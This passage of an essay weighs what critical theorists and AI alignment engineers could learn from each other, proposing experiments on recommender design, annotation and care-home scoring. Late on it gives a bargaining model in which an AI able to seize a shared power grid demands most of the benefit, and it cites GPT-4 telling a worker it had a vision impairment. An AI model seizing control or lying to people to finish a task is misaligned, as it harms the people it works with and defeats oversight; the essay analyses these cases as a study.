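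Olah mentions neither Guardini nor the technocratic paradigm, so his speech doesn't show that either influenced him. Even if an outside critique such as the encyclical is right, it can't change the incentives Olah describes unless customers, employees or governments act on it. Until they do, laboratories that profit from skipping safety tests will continue to profit. The Vatican may have a way to press for such action. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s co-founder will speak at the Vatican launch* reports that the Vatican had announced a commission on AI nine days before.

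### Taking the names out

A sceptic may say that most of these borrowings are ornamental, and one way to check is to ask what each argument would lose without its philosopher. Gabriel and Ghazavi would lose nothing without Heidegger. Without Husserl, Worley would lose the claim about consciousness but keep both conditions of his definition. Razeghi could keep the formula and the recorded reasons without Gadamer, but would have less reason to expect the meaning of a principle to change as people apply it. D'Amato's conclusion, which alignment researchers have the strongest reason to reject, depends most on its source, because little besides Foucault's idea of a subject would lead anyone to want a machine that can resist.

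Mathematics can also be ornamental. Worley's notation for noemata can't be used to calculate anything, although his simpler first formula exposed a mistake. The check would be unfair to a writer such as Thomson, who uses Heidegger to slow readers down and isn't trying to improve a method.

### What critics could give engineers

Engineers who align a system with people's preferences usually take those preferences as given, whereas critical theorists ask how people came to have them. Suppose a music service learns that a listener finishes more songs when each resembles the one before. At the start of the year she enjoys jazz, folk and opera. By the end she hears little but one kind of dance music, though she has rated the service higher every month. Critics could suggest which designs narrow people's tastes and who profits. The company could then pay a random group of listeners to do without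 the service for a month and ask which version of it they wanted back. This exchange between critics and engineers would succeed if it revealed a bad design that the monthly ratings had not shown.

Researchers could use the question about the father's car to test whether a theory of interpretation helps. One group of annotators would get a list of principles twice as long as the original. Another would keep the original list and get a searchable record of the reasons people gave in earlier cases. Both groups would then judge new cases. If members of the second group agreed with each other more often, and outsiders thought their decisions at least as good, hermeneutics would have improved a method. If the group with the longer list did just as well, engineers could do without hermeneutics.

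Critics also know how institutions bend their own rules. If a laboratory promised to delay any model that failed a safety test, the Horkheimer of the 1930s would have asked who loses money during a delay and who can overrule the safety team. A critic could use the answers to predict, in writing and before the next release, which promises the laboratory will break first. Unless she predicted this better than people who had read only the published policy, her analysis would add nothing to the general suspicion that companies are motivated by money.

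### What engineers could give critics

Alignment researchers could help critics state their premises clearly enough for others to dispute. A Heideggerian who objects to AI companions in a care home assumes that people who handle values as numbers come to see them as stock. Most engineers would reject that premise, but someone has to write it down first. An exchange would succeed if both sides agreed on which premise divided them, even if neither changed its mind.

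They could then test the premise with an experiment. Twenty of forty care homes, chosen at random, would start scoring each resident's contentment every evening. After a year, staff in all forty would describe the residents they knew best, and readers who didn't know which homes used scores would count the details that no score could cover. If both groups included about as many of these details, the Heideggerian would have some reason to doubt the premise. She might reply that enframing had already shaped the staff in all forty homes. That could be true, but then adding or removing scores would make no difference. The experiment would succeed if its results led a critic to drop the objection or a care home to stop scoring.

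A formal model could show when mutual alignment would be safe. Suppose people and an AI can run a power grid together and must divide a benefit worth 10 units. If the AI would get only 2 by refusing, people can offer it 3 and keep 7. If it could seize the grid and get 9 alone, it has no reason to accept less than 9, and people keep at most 1. Foucault held that power is exercised only over free subjects. In this model, people remain free in that sense only while the AI needs something from them. The model would be worth borrowing if D'Amato or another Foucauldian used it to say how capable such an AI could safely become.

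Critics most need an account of systems that act by themselves. Ellul's technique has no plans of its own, and Horkheimer would look for whoever profits, but neither explains why GPT-4 told a worker that it had a vision impairment. Gabriel and Ghazavi recommend the American philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had goals, whether or not it has a mind. A critic who did this would expect GPT-4 to tell a different lie if the worker asked a different question, and to tell the truth if that would get the puzzle solved. The borrowing would succeed if the critic could predict such behaviour in a test she hadn't seen and then use the prediction to ask who had let a program hire people.
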